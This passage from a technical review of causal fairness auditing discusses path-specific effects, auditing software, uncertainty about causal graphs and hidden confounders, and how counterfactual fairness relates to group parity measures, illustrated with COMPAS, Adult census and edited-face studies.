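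The path had almost no effect on whether patients received ventilation, but it was associated with longer ventilation for Black patients. Ignoring the other mediators could make the estimates larger or change their sign.

These results are limited evidence about the device because V includes the patient's true oxygen level as well as the oximeter's error. The effect along this path therefore also reflects real differences in oxygen levels between Black and White patients. The effect also isn't identified if W and V share a hidden cause, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an undiagnosed lung disease could easily affect both a patient's breathing rate and their oxygen level.

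Selection may also bias the results. The study included only patients who stayed at least 24 hours and had an oximeter reading followed within five minutes by a matching blood measurement. Doctors probably take more arterial samples from patients they are worried about, so the study may be missing patients whose falsely high readings reassured their doctors.

The margins of error in the table also look too small. A simple ventilation rate based on 4,897 admissions would normally have a margin of around one percentage point, about ten times the margin reported for the Boston data. A path-specific difference can vary less than the rate, but the gap in duration between the two databases shows that the results depend heavily on which hospitals contribute the data.

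### What software leaves to the user

Several programs now automate these calculations. Plečko and Bareinboim's R package, faircause, estimates the effects with double machine learning. It also checks whether the effects are identified when the user reports a hidden common cause, and suggests when to divide a group of variables more finely.

*CausalFairnessInAction* (Mahajan, 2025) describes a Python library developed at Amazon. The user labels each variable as a protected attribute, mediator or confounder. The library then splits the gap in predictions into direct, indirect and spurious parts, splits differences in error rates, and tests for counterfactual fairness. That test also needs a full causal graph. For a model trained on the Adult records, the library attributes 16.5 points of a 20.3-point gender gap to the direct effect and 3.9 to mediators such as education and occupation. The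 library doesn't calculate path-specific effects or margins of error.

The library's treatment of error rates is less useful. Effects that condition on the true outcome are often not identified when there are mediators, so the library removes the mediators and retrains the classifier. The results therefore describe a different classifier from the one the user wanted to audit. On the Adult data, the retrained classifier predicted a low income for everyone, so there were no differences to explain.

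The library's individual results also need checking. Mahajan reports a racial gap of 0.978 with no confounders for a model that predicts law students' grades, but calls the model counterfactually fair because changing a student's race barely alters the prediction. Mahajan takes this as a sign that group and individual fairness can differ. But without confounders, the individual changes must average to the group gap, so the two results can't both be correct for the same causal model.

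*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* describes FairMind, a 2026 program that adds a written explanation. The user chooses the outcome, attribute, mediators and confounders, and the program calculates the effects with the mediation formula. It passes only the results to a language model, whose instructions forbid it to invent numbers. In a test with 395 student records, a language model that received the raw data miscalculated the total effect and misjudged the mediator's contribution. It is sensible not to let the language model do the calculations, but the report can't be more reliable than the user's choice of which variables fill each role.

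The paper analyses the Adult data twice. Setting the result given earlier (Analysis 1) beside the second one shows how much the labels matter.

| | Analysis 1 | Analysis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders | Education | Relationship (family role), native country |
| Mediators | Working hours | Working hours, occupation |
| Gender gap in low income | About 19 points | 17.4 points |
| Direct effect | About 16 points | −0.5 points |
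| Spurious effect | Not the main part | 16.8 points |

A reader would conclude from the first report that gender directly explains most of the gap, and from the second that it explains almost none. Both choices of confounders are doubtful. Education is more natural as a mediator, because gender can influence education but education can't influence gender. Family role can also depend on gender. The original Adult records have separate categories for husbands and wives, so each of these categories contains almost only one gender.

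FairMind can hide this kind of problem because it adds one imaginary record to every possible combination of values. This avoids division by zero, but it gives a yes-or-no outcome a probability of 50% wherever there are no data. In the basic hiring example, the program would use an acceptance rate of 50% for men with one or two years of experience. With plenty of data elsewhere, it would estimate the direct effect for women as 2/6, twice the true value of 1/6, and the language model would explain that estimate as confidently as any other.

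## Audits when the causal graph is uncertain or causes are hidden

The methods described so far require a causal graph as input. Auditors seldom know the right graph, and there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs for ten variables. Causal discovery algorithms use the associations in a dataset to rule out most of them, but the remaining graphs can imply very different switch rates. Many of these algorithms assume that the dataset includes every common cause of its variables.

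### Different graphs, same data

Suppose a dataset lists people's sex, occupation and salary. Men and women earn different amounts overall, but within each occupation sex and salary are unrelated. Four graphs connect sex to occupation and occupation to salary.

| Graph | Sex and salary overall | Sex and salary within an occupation | What could change if a woman had been a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| sex → occupation → salary | associated | unrelated | occupation and salary |
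| sex ← occupation → salary | associated | unrelated | nothing else |
| sex ← occupation ← salary | associated | unrelated | nothing else |
| sex → occupation ← salary | unrelated | associated | occupation only |

The data rule out the bottom graph, because if sex and salary both influenced occupation, they would be associated among people in the same occupation. The other three graphs imply the same pattern of associations (they are Markov equivalent), so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. A classifier that uses salary might have a high PSR for women under the top graph, but its PSR would be zero under the other two.

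Discovery algorithms usually report the whole class as one partly directed graph, here "sex — occupation — salary", with plain lines where the direction is unknown. Arrows that meet at a variable, as in the bottom row, keep their direction when the two causes aren't linked to each other, because this arrangement produces its own pattern of associations (Chikahara, 2026, *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*).

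Background knowledge can settle the example, since an occupation doesn't cause a person's sex, but other links are harder to settle. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, describe a rejected mortgage applicant whose data fit two explanations, that savings reduce debt or that debt prevents saving. The easiest way to get approved under either explanation would fail under the other.

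### Calculating switch rates for every graph

Valério and colleagues replace the single graph with a collection of plausible ones:

1. The auditor states what is known about the graph, such as which variables come first and which arrows are forbidden or required.
2. A program draws many new samples from the training data, with replacement, and runs a discovery algorithm on each. This step, called bootstrapping, shows how much the graph depends on the particular people in the data.
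3. The program lists every graph in each resulting equivalence class.
4. It fits linear equations to each graph and uses them to calculate a counterfactual record for every person in a separate test set.
5. The classifier makes predictions for these records, which gives one PSR and one NSR per graph. The auditor reports the average and the range that covers 95% of the graphs.

They also measure how much the graphs disagree. If a share p of the graphs contains a particular arrow, the entropy of that arrow is

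H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An arrow's entropy is 0 if all or none of the graphs contain it, and 1 if half of them do. The graph entropy is the average over all arrows that appear in at least one graph. For the three equivalent graphs above, it is 0.92, close to the maximum of 1.

A simulation generated 1,000 people with a yes-or-no attribute A and two numerical features, X1 and X2. The classifiers received only the features. The table shows the PSR of one classifier, a gradient-boosting model, which combines many small decision trees. This PSR is for people with A = 0, if their A had been 1 instead.

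| What the auditor assumes | Graphs | Entropy | PSR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 327 | 0.77 | 0.210 (0 to 0.678) |
| A comes before X1 and X2 | 109 | 0.37 | 0.595 (0.503 to 0.712) |
| A comes first, then X1, then X2 | 100 | 0.15 | 0.588 (0.500 to 0.704) |
| A does not directly affect X1 | 209 | 0.54 | 0.003 (0 to 0.048) |
| A does not directly affect X2 | 100 | 0.83 | 0.187 (0 to 0.644) |

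Hardly any of the graphs have a PSR near the average of 0.210. The published counts and entropies imply that 91 of the 100 samples produced the chain A — X1 — X2, which has three versions, and that nine produced a graph linking all three variables, which has six. A comes first in a third of the resulting 327 graphs. The PSR is around 0.6 in those and zero in most of the rest. An auditor would learn more from a list of the separate values than from their average.

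The row with a PSR of 0.003 shows that a false assumption can produce a narrow interval, in this case the narrowest in the table. The assumption is false because the simulation sets A as if by a coin toss, so A's association with X1 can only come from an effect of A on X1. The entropy of the arrows around A doesn't reveal the error either, since it is lower in this row (0.26) than under the correct assumption that A comes first (0.37).

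### Court records and census records

Valério and colleagues then used the Broward County records, known as the COMPAS dataset after the risk software that the courts used. They audited three classifiers of their own rather than that software. The classifiers predicted reoffending within two years without receiving the defendant's race. The auditor assumed that race, age and sex come before criminal history and the current charge, and that race, age and sex do not affect one another.

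| Classifier | White defendants, had they been Black: PSR | Black defendants, had they been White: NSR |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.2% (41.7 to 42.3) | 37.2% (36.7 to 37.3) |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% (28.8 to 28.8) | 28.2% (28.2 to 28.2) |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% (24.5 to 29.1) | 39.1% (37.4 to 41.7) |

Without these assumptions, the average rates were lower and the intervals wider. The assumptions also reduced the number of graphs from 1,061 to 352.

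The interval from 28.8% to 28.8% shows only how much the PSR varies from graph to graph, which is very little. It leaves out sampling error, which would be about 2.5 percentage points in each direction even if the PSR were calculated from all 1,230 defendants in the test.

In an invented example, Black defendants have on average two more prior convictions and 0.5 more juvenile offences than White defendants of the same age and sex. The graphs may differ on whether juvenile offences lead to later convictions. But race has no causes in any of them, and hidden causes are ruled out, so race must account for the whole difference. In a linear model, changing a White defendant's race to Black therefore adds two convictions and 0.5 juvenile offences, whichever way the other arrows point. Small variations between samples often have no effect on a classifier built from decision trees, because its output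 changes only when a feature crosses a cut-off.

So the assumptions about race largely determine the result before the algorithm searches for a graph. The interval would be much wider if it also covered models with hidden causes, or models in which race affects people with similar records differently.

For the Adult census records, the classifiers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, again without receiving the person's sex. With no assumptions about the graph, the audit found little sign of discrimination, but its estimates were very uncertain. When the auditor assumed that age, sex, race and native country came before all other variables in the graph, the estimated NSR for counterfactually changing men to women rose and its interval narrowed. Valério and colleagues conclude with high confidence that the classifiers disadvantage women.

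Yet the graph entropy rose from 0.50 to 0.67. The graphs varied more in their arrows but less in their switch rates, which is possible because many of the arrows that differed don't affect the rates. Valério and colleagues suggest that rising entropy indicates that the data do not support an assumption. That can't be a reliable rule, since the assumption here includes the fact that a person's job doesn't determine their sex. The published counts for this test, 29 equivalence classes and 16 graphs from ten samples, also contain an error, because each sample produces one class and each class contains at least one graph.

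### Disagreement between discovery algorithms

Different algorithms can find different causal graphs in the same data, and bootstrapping only one of them doesn't show this. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three algorithms on the Adult records. PC, which tests whether variables remain associated when others are held fixed, found a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect paths. GES, which searches for the graph with the best statistical score, also found the direct arrow from sex but no path from race to salary. FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, found a fully directed path to salary from only one of the four personal characteristics examined, marital status.

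Zanna and colleagues point out that an auditor who had run only GES could correctly report that it found no path from race to salary in these data, but not that race has no effect on salary. They propose attaching a "Causal Card" to each claim, listing the graphs considered, the known omissions and whether the claim holds under the alternatives. They have not yet tested whether such cards change what organisations do.

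The choice of graph can also change a variable's role. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of gender on deaths among 299 heart failure patients. A medical expert helped draw a graph with 27 links, and four algorithms recovered between six and ten of them. Replacing the expert's graph with the one from FCI turned all but one of the mediators into confounders. The direct effect changed from −6.9 to +3.2 percentage points, and the indirect effect from −4.5 to +5.0. These changes of sign mean little, because the estimates under the expert's graph had standard deviations above 39 points. The expert's graph is also a doubtful standard, since it relies on one person's judgment and contains loops, which these causal models do not allow.

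Some methods are designed to give a result that holds in every graph. Chikahara trains a classifier to limit the worst-case unfairness across the equivalence class of graphs, and reduces the number of graphs by grouping related variables, such as a set of medical tests. The method addresses average predictions for groups, not individual flips, and assumes no hidden common causes.

Requiring a result to hold in every graph is demanding, but relaxing that requirement can make results less reliable. In a simulation with 20 variables, Li and colleagues found advice that should have worked under every graph for 341 of 1,000 rejected people, and it would have worked for 251 of them. When they allowed the advice to fail under some graphs, they could advise 436 people, but it would have worked for only 184. An audit finding that holds in most of the graphs considered can likewise be wrong in the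 true one.

### Allowing for hidden common causes

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, audited the COMPAS software itself without assuming that the dataset contains every common cause. They started with the FCI algorithm and removed graphs that contradicted background knowledge, such as the fact that prior convictions can't affect a person's race.

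When causes are hidden, the data usually can't determine the direct, indirect and spurious effects, so Rho and colleagues calculate a range for each. They model every defendant as belonging to one of a limited number of hidden types, where a type represents all the unrecorded circumstances that affect several variables at once. They prove that a modest number of types is enough to reproduce any dataset of this kind, together with the effect being measured. For example, if four yes-or-no variables share hidden causes, each hidden cause needs 2⁴ + 1 = 17 types.

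The program begins by guessing how common each type is and then repeats four steps:

1. Assign each defendant a type that could have produced their record.
2. Choose equations that turn these types into the recorded values.
3. Update the estimate of how common each type is.
4. Calculate the effect that this model implies.

Rho and colleagues discard the first 2,000 rounds, keep the next 4,000 and report the range of the middle 95% of the results. In a simulation with 50,000 people, these ranges contained the true effects.

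The COMPAS audit used two values for every variable. Race was Black or any other, age was over or under 30, and a risk score above 5 out of 10 counted as high. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each part contributes to the difference in high scores between groups.

| Comparison | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, compared with all others | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
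| Over 30, compared with under 30 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
| Men, compared with women | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

The zeros follow from the chosen graph and were not estimated. The graph has no causal path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects must be zero and the spurious effect must equal the observed gap. The range of 23.5 to 27.7 points therefore adds only a margin of error to the raw difference of 25.4.

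Rho and colleagues interpret this range as how much a non-Black person's chance of a high score would increase if that person had been Black. That can't be right under their own graph, in which changing someone's race changes nothing else. The range is for a spurious effect, which compares two different groups of people.

The ranges for age and sex are too wide to be of much use. The spurious effect of age could be large in either direction. Rho and colleagues calculated the direct effect of age in two ways, and even its sign is uncertain. It ranged from −23.5 to 0.1 points for a change from under 30 to over 30, and from −0.4 to 9.8 when averaged over all defendants. For sex, the ranges for the indirect and spurious effects both include zero.

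These ranges can also be too narrow. Models that fit the data equally well can imply different effects, and the program's initial assumptions influence how often it picks each model. The middle 95% of the results may therefore leave out effects that are consistent with the data. Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest results to approximate the full range.

### Why two COMPAS audits disagree

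One audit of the Broward County records finds that race changes a large share of predictions, and the other finds that race has no causal effect. The table shows where the audits differ.

| | Valério and colleagues | Rho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they audited | Three classifiers trained on recorded reoffending | The risk scores from the courts' software |
| Race | Black or White, with everyone else excluded | Black or any other |
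| Variables that race can affect | Criminal history and the current charge | None on a path to the score |
| Hidden common causes | Ruled out | Allowed |
| Equations | Linear | Any that fit the yes-or-no data |
| Measure | Share of decisions that flip | Parts of the gap between groups |
| Main result for race | PSR of 26.5% to 42.2% | Spurious effect of 23.5 to 27.7 points |

The difference in what they audited can't explain the disagreement. Plečko and Bareinboim's analysis of the courts' software, described earlier, found direct and indirect effects of race using a graph in which race affects criminal history and there are no hidden causes. They grouped defendants differently, but that alone wouldn't reduce those effects to zero.

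The main reason is that the audits explain the association between race and prior convictions differently. Suppose a classifier flags anyone with more than two convictions, a group that includes 60% of Black defendants and 35% of other defendants. These figures are also invented.

- **Race affects convictions.** Valério and colleagues' assumptions leave no other explanation for the difference. If the other defendants had been Black, the classifier would have flagged 60% of them instead of 35%. At least 25 of every 65 unflagged people would therefore switch, which is a PSR of 38% or more.
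- **A hidden cause affects both.** In Rho and colleagues' graph, something unrecorded explains why race and convictions go together. Changing a person's race leaves their convictions as they are, so nobody switches and the PSR is zero.

FCI often can't distinguish an arrow from a hidden common cause because the records are identical in both cases. Where both were possible, Rho and colleagues chose the hidden cause. Their program can combine the results of several graphs, but they used only one for each attribute. If they had included a graph in which race affects convictions, the causal effects of race would no longer have been zero by construction.

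A hidden cause of this kind would have to influence a person's race, or at least be linked to it from birth. Where the person's parents lived could be one. Rho and colleagues give the defendant's zip code as an example, but, as noted earlier, zip code may be a mediator instead. They still regard the spurious effect as unfair, because software that can infer a person's zip code could use it to discriminate.

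Ruling out hidden causes is also unsafe, because family wealth and place of birth are missing from the records and both could be linked to race and to later convictions. An auditor who can't rule out either explanation should report a range from zero to the high PSR and state the assumptions behind each end.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis is a compromise between ruling out hidden causes and allowing hidden causes of any strength. The auditor assumes a hidden cause of limited strength, calculates how much it could change the result, and repeats the calculation for stronger causes. Experts then judge whether a cause strong enough to overturn the finding is plausible.

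Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) brought this approach to counterfactual audits in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*. They built a predictor that would be counterfactually fair if their model had no hidden causes. They then assumed that the background factors behind two features, such as students' earlier grades and admission test scores, were correlated because of an unrecorded cause. After refitting the model with this correlation, they changed each student's race and measured the average squared change in the prediction. With more than two features, they searched for the combination of correlations, within a chosen limit, that made this change largest.

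Kilbertus and colleagues tried this on law students' records and on a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service. In both, unfairness rose quickly when they introduced a small correlation, then changed little until the correlation was very high. They suspect that faults in the model caused the early rise and numerical problems caused the late rise. The fair predictor always scored better than two ordinary ones, but the comparison was uneven because they scored the ordinary predictors by their distance from the fair predictor's output, not by the change when a person's race changes.

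The method allows for hidden causes that connect features with each other, but not with the protected attribute. It therefore can't settle the dispute about race and convictions, which concerns a hidden cause of race. In a purely linear model, a hidden cause that connects only features wouldn't alter the total effect of race, for the same reason that the direction of the arrows between features made no difference in the COMPAS audit. Such a cause matters when relationships are nonlinear, or when the auditor counts only some paths as unfair.

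*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) covers hidden causes and limits their strength with a number Γ (gamma). Γ = 1 means there are no hidden causes. Γ = 2 means that, among people with the same recorded confounders, any hidden circumstance can be at most twice as common in one group as in the other.

In the lending example from the previous section, 60% of women and 30% of men have low incomes. Suppose a hidden cause, such as region, links sex and income but affects the decision only through income.

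| Women, had they been men | No hidden causes (Γ = 1) | Γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a low income | 30% | 15% to 60% |
| Approval rate | 65% | 50% to 72.5% |
| Direct part of the gap | 14 points | 14 points |
| Indirect part | 15 points | 0 to 22.5 points |
| Spurious part | 0 | −7.5 to 15 points |

The direct part stays the same because it uses the incomes women actually have. The indirect part could be zero only if Γ is at least 2. Anyone who claims that sex has no effect on income therefore has to name hidden circumstances that are at least twice as common in one group. For the classifier that uses convictions, the threshold is about 1.7. The two COMPAS audits could be compared in the same way, by asking whether differences in family background are large enough to explain the association without any effect of race.

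Schröder and colleagues also train a neural network to keep the worst possible direct, indirect and spurious effects small. In a simulation with a strong hidden cause, an ordinary network's indirect effect lay between −0.25 and −0.14. Training that ignored the hidden cause reduced this to between −0.04 and −0.02, and their method reduced it to between −0.02 and −0.01. The ranges contained the true effects whenever Γ was large enough, but we can't tell from real data how large it needs to be. In a survey of US prisoners, the ordinary network predicted much longer sentences for non-White drug offenders than for White ones, while their network predicted similar sentences for both groups. The true effects are unknown in this survey, so nobody can check whether their network removed only the unfair part of the difference, and all of it.

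These ranges concern average effects, so they don't directly limit the number of flips. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) describe a more general method that can in *The Fragility of Fairness*. The auditor writes the measure as a formula, such as the overall switch rate, P(Ŷ(1) ≠ Ŷ(0)), and states how strong a fault in the data might be. An optimisation program then finds the smallest and largest values of the measure that are consistent with the data and that limit. They tested the method only on group measures. They also checked 14 standard fairness datasets for three faults: outcomes that stand in for what the decision-maker wants to know, missing groups of people, and outcomes influenced by the decision-maker's other policies. Every dataset had at least one of these faults, and about 60% had all three. A range that allows only for hidden common causes is therefore likely to be too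 narrow.

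## How counterfactual measures relate to group parity

A counterfactual audit needs a causal model, and some of the model's assumptions can't be tested. Demographic parity needs only a count of the positive predictions in each group, so the audit would be unnecessary if the two always gave the same result. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two are nearly equivalent and give a theorem for each direction of the equivalence.

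### The claim that they are equivalent

One theorem says that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. In the hiring example, if no woman's prediction would change had she been a man, then women's acceptance rate equals the rate they would have as men. If women and men also have the same mix of background factors, that rate equals the men's actual rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

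The middle step assumes that background factors are independent of the protected attribute, so the gap between the groups has no spurious part. Rosenblatt and Witter defend this assumption partly on moral grounds. They treat background factors as things within a person's control, and object to any model in which a person's worthiness depends on race or gender. But background factors can differ between groups for ordinary reasons, such as the region applicants come from.

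The other theorem says that any predictor with demographic parity can become counterfactually fair after a trivial modification. Its proof has three steps:

1. Take a predictor that accepts women and men at the same rate.
2. Treat its output for each person as that person's background factor. Because the rates are equal, this factor is independent of sex, as the definition requires.
3. Define a new predictor that simply returns the factor. Changing a person's sex leaves the factor alone, so the prediction stays the same.

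The new predictor makes the same decisions as the old one. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects the second step. Calling something a background factor means claiming that it would have been the same if the person's sex had been different, and relabelling the classifier's output doesn't make that true. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, calls the mistake reification, which means treating a mathematical construct as a real cause.

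Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a predictor that satisfies parity can fail counterfactual fairness when the causal model is fixed in advance. Their theorem covers the case where the analyst can "build a causal model of our choice". An auditor can't choose the model freely, because it has to describe how people's records came about.

### Equal rates with many flips

Suppose the employer in the basic hiring example now accepts women with at least four years of experience and men with at least six. It accepts half of each group, so demographic parity holds. Whether any decision flips depends on how much experience each woman would have had as a man. The table gives three possibilities for the six kinds of women, who have one to six years. In the middle column, a woman with three years would have had six as a man, and a woman with four years would have had five.

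| Cell | Every woman keeps her rank | The two middle women swap ranks | All ranks reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent positive (CP) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Switched to negative (SN) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Switched to positive (SP) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Consistent negative (CN) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **PSR and NSR** | **0%** | **33%** | **100%** |

The employer's records would be identical in all three cases. Complete reversal is implausible, but in the middle column only two women change rank and a third of the decisions still flip.

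Silva makes the same point with normally distributed scores. The predictor is the number of standard deviations by which a person's score X lies above or below the average for their group:

Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A

Here μ_A and σ_A are the group's mean and standard deviation. The predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. Counterfactual fairness depends on ρ, the correlation between the score a person would have as a woman and the score they would have as a man. Only one of these scores can be observed for each person, so neither records nor experiments can determine ρ.

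If the classifier accepts everyone who scores above their group's average, the share of decisions that flip is arccos(ρ)/π, by a standard result for normal distributions. This share is zero if ρ = 1, 14% if ρ = 0.9 and a third if ρ = 0.5. Parity therefore guarantees counterfactual fairness here only if ρ = 1, which means that everyone would keep their rank in the other group's distribution, as rank matching assumes.

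In Rosenblatt and Witter's experiments on law school, health and loan data, two simple methods that rescale each group's scores to a common distribution beat three methods from Kusner and colleagues on fairness, accuracy and speed. The result is weaker evidence against those three methods because one of them wasn't tested as designed. It is meant to use only features that the protected attribute doesn't affect, but Rosenblatt and Witter considered such features too rare to be practical and used every feature except the protected attribute. Silva points out that this is fairness through unawareness, the approach that counterfactual fairness was meant to replace.

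### No flips with unequal rates

The opposite failure can occur only when there is a common cause, such as region in the regional version of the hiring example. In that version, U runs from 2 to 7 for men and from 1 to 6 for women. If the employer keeps the cut-offs of four and six years, it accepts anyone with U of at least 4.

| | CP | SN | SP | CN | Acceptance rate | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
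| Women, had they been men | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3/6 | 0 |
| Men, had they been women | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4/6 | 0 |

The employer's decision about each applicant doesn't depend on sex, yet men get the job more often. Rosenblatt and Witter suggest using their first theorem as a quick test, since it implies that a predictor that fails parity can't be counterfactually fair. Here the test would wrongly classify the employer's decisions as counterfactually unfair.

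Demographic parity requires only that the direct, indirect and spurious parts of a gap cancel out, whereas the causal version that Edström and colleagues build on requires each part to be zero. In the table of equal rates, the direct advantage that women get from the lower cut-off offsets their indirect disadvantage in experience. In the regional table, the causal effects offset each other for every individual, but the spurious part remains.

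### Choosing a group measure from the causal graph

Group rates can still be good evidence of counterfactual unfairness if the auditor knows how the data arose. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, work out which group measure to check in three common situations. Besides demographic parity and equalized odds, they consider calibration, which holds when people with the same prediction have the same chance of the outcome regardless of group.

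In the graphs below, R stands for the features that the protected attribute A does not affect, and W for those it does. Square brackets mark selection, meaning that the dataset includes only some people.

```
Measurement error:
R ──→ true outcome ──→ recorded outcome ←── A ──→ W

Selection on the outcome:
R ←── outcome ──→ [in the data] ←── A ──→ W

Selection on the features:
outcome ←── R ──→ [in the data] ←── A ──→ W
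```

A counterfactually fair predictor uses only R, so the question in each graph is how R relates to A.

**Measurement error corresponds to demographic parity.** Suppose race affects whether the police record an offence but not whether a person commits one (R). R is then unrelated to race, so a prediction based on R is positive equally often in each group, as demographic parity requires.

**Selection on the outcome corresponds to equalized odds.** Suppose sick people and wealthy people are both more likely to have a laboratory test, and the dataset contains only people who had one. Poor patients in the data will then be sick more often than wealthy ones, perhaps 80% compared with 40%. If the test flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones in both groups, it flags 74% of the poor patients and 42% of the wealthy ones, so parity fails even though the error rates are equal.

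**Selection on the features corresponds to calibration.** Suppose a bank's customers chose it partly because of their finances and partly because of their group. Financial records will differ between the groups in the bank's data, and approval and error rates may differ too. But people with the same R still have the same chance of repaying, whichever group they belong to.

Anthis and Veitch tested this on the Adult census records, using an invented protected attribute and adding each kind of bias in turn. The table shows the differences between groups, in percentage points, for a predictor designed to be counterfactually fair.

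| Bias in the data | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.1 | 9.1 | −81.6 |
| Selection on the outcome | 13.2 | −0.2 | 22.3 |
| Selection on the features | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

In every row, only the measure identified by the theory is close to zero. An auditor who checked calibration on data with measurement error would find an 82-point gap in a predictor that ignores the protected attribute's effects.

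These results need three assumptions. The attribute must have no common cause with the other variables, which excludes the regional example. Once the attribute is known, only R can carry information about the outcome. The third is faithfulness, meaning that causal effects never cancel exactly.

Faithfulness is a reasonable assumption about nature but a poor one about classifiers, because developers often train them to equalise group rates, as the employer with cut-offs of four and six years did. An auditor can therefore rely on a failed test more than on a passed one. If the graph is right and the relevant error rates differ, some predictions must depend on the protected attribute, whereas equal rates may only mean that the developer balanced them.

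The calibration result also doesn't always hold for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose 70% of people with fair financial records repay their loans and 90% of people with strong ones do, whatever their sex, and the bank approves both groups. If half of the approved women and three quarters of the approved men have strong records, then 80% of these women will repay and 85% of the men. Calibration fails even though the bank ignores sex, because a single approval category mixes people with different chances of repaying. It holds for a score that gives each person's chance of repaying.

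### Edited faces

Researchers had little evidence on how prediction flips relate to group gaps in photographs, because nobody has a picture of the same person with another sex. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses edited pictures. An image generator altered photographs from two standard collections, CelebA and LFW, following instructions such as "turn the woman into a man". Five people then checked whether features such as facial hair, jawline and skin texture had changed correctly and the rest of the face had stayed the same. Of 1,352 edited images, 374 passed (230 from CelebA and 144 from LFW). Five other people judged that the sex had changed correctly in 97% of the CelebA images and 99% of the LFW ones.

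The classifiers had to recognise blond hair in CelebA and smiles in LFW. The study measured flips with the overall switch rate on the edited images. It measured group gaps on the full test sets. The gap is the largest difference between the sexes in how often the classifier gives a particular answer to people with the same true label. The table compares four ways of training.

| Training method | CelebA: switch rate | CelebA: group gap | LFW: switch rate | LFW: group gap |
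|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 18.1% | 7.7 points |
| Counterfactual pairing | 2.5% | 51.0 points | 9.2% | 8.7 points |
| Group matching | 4.6% | 19.0 points | 16.1% | 2.2 points |
| Counterfactual distillation | 4.4% | 13.2 points | 7.9% | 1.9 points |

Counterfactual pairing penalises the classifier for responding differently to an original image and its edited version. It removed three quarters of the flips in CelebA and half of those in LFW, but both group gaps rose slightly, though by no more than the results varied between training runs.

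Jung and colleagues attribute this to features that are correlated with sex but unchanged by the editing. To test one such feature, hair length, they lengthened or shortened the hair in 160 CelebA photographs and counted how often the prediction changed. It changed in 15% of cases for the ordinary classifier and 20% for the one trained by pairing. The classifier trained by pairing apparently relied more on hair once it could no longer use beards and jawlines as a shortcut. Jung and colleagues also prove that, under their causal model, the group gap of a counterfactually fair classifier can't exceed the largest effect that any such correlated feature has on its predictions.

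The paper's method, counterfactual distillation, trains a new classifier to produce the same output for both versions of a face: the average of an ordinary classifier's outputs for the two. With the new classifier, the hair edits changed 11% of predictions, and the group gaps fell sharply. Accuracy also fell, from 95.5% to 93.1% on CelebA and from 90.9% to 89.3% on LFW.

Group matching makes the classifier's internal representations of men and women more alike. In LFW it had the reverse failure, nearly closing the gap but leaving most of the flips. The paper's conclusion that methods aimed at groups have little effect on flips fits LFW better than CelebA, where group matching more than halved the switch rate. In their clinical experiments, Pinto and colleagues had looked for the pattern seen in LFW, in which group fairness hides individual flips.

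The switch rates are based on few images. A rate of 2.5% is about six of the 230 CelebA faces. The checkers had rejected 80% of the edited men but 57% of the edited women, so most of the remaining originals were women.

The switch rate also depends on how the causal graph treats hair. In the study's graph, sex doesn't cause hair length, which is true of sex as biology. But social expectations about men and women influence how people wear their hair, and hair was a natural mediator in the FlipTest hiring example. If the study's graph also made hair a mediator, a counterfactual photograph would often need different hair, and the classifier trained by pairing might no longer have a low switch rate. Part of the disagreement between flips and group gaps therefore comes from measuring flips along only some of the paths from sex to the prediction.

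### The criticism from consequences

An organisation shouldn't necessarily try to bring counterfactual measures to zero, even where they add information. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, by Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, shows what can happen if it does, using the example of a college with a limited number of places and 100,000 simulated applicants. In this example, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and test score. It wants to admit people who will graduate and to have a diverse student body.

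In this example, the college can satisfy counterfactual fairness only by holding a lottery. Suppose the applicants with the best chance of admission have an 80% chance. Counterfactual fairness requires that their average chance would also be 80% if they belonged to the other group. Nobody's chance is above 80%, so every score they might have had in the other group must give exactly 80%. If every score was possible for them, everyone in the other group has an 80% chance. By the same argument in reverse, so does everyone in the first group. If places are limited, everyone's chance is the share of applicants the college can take.

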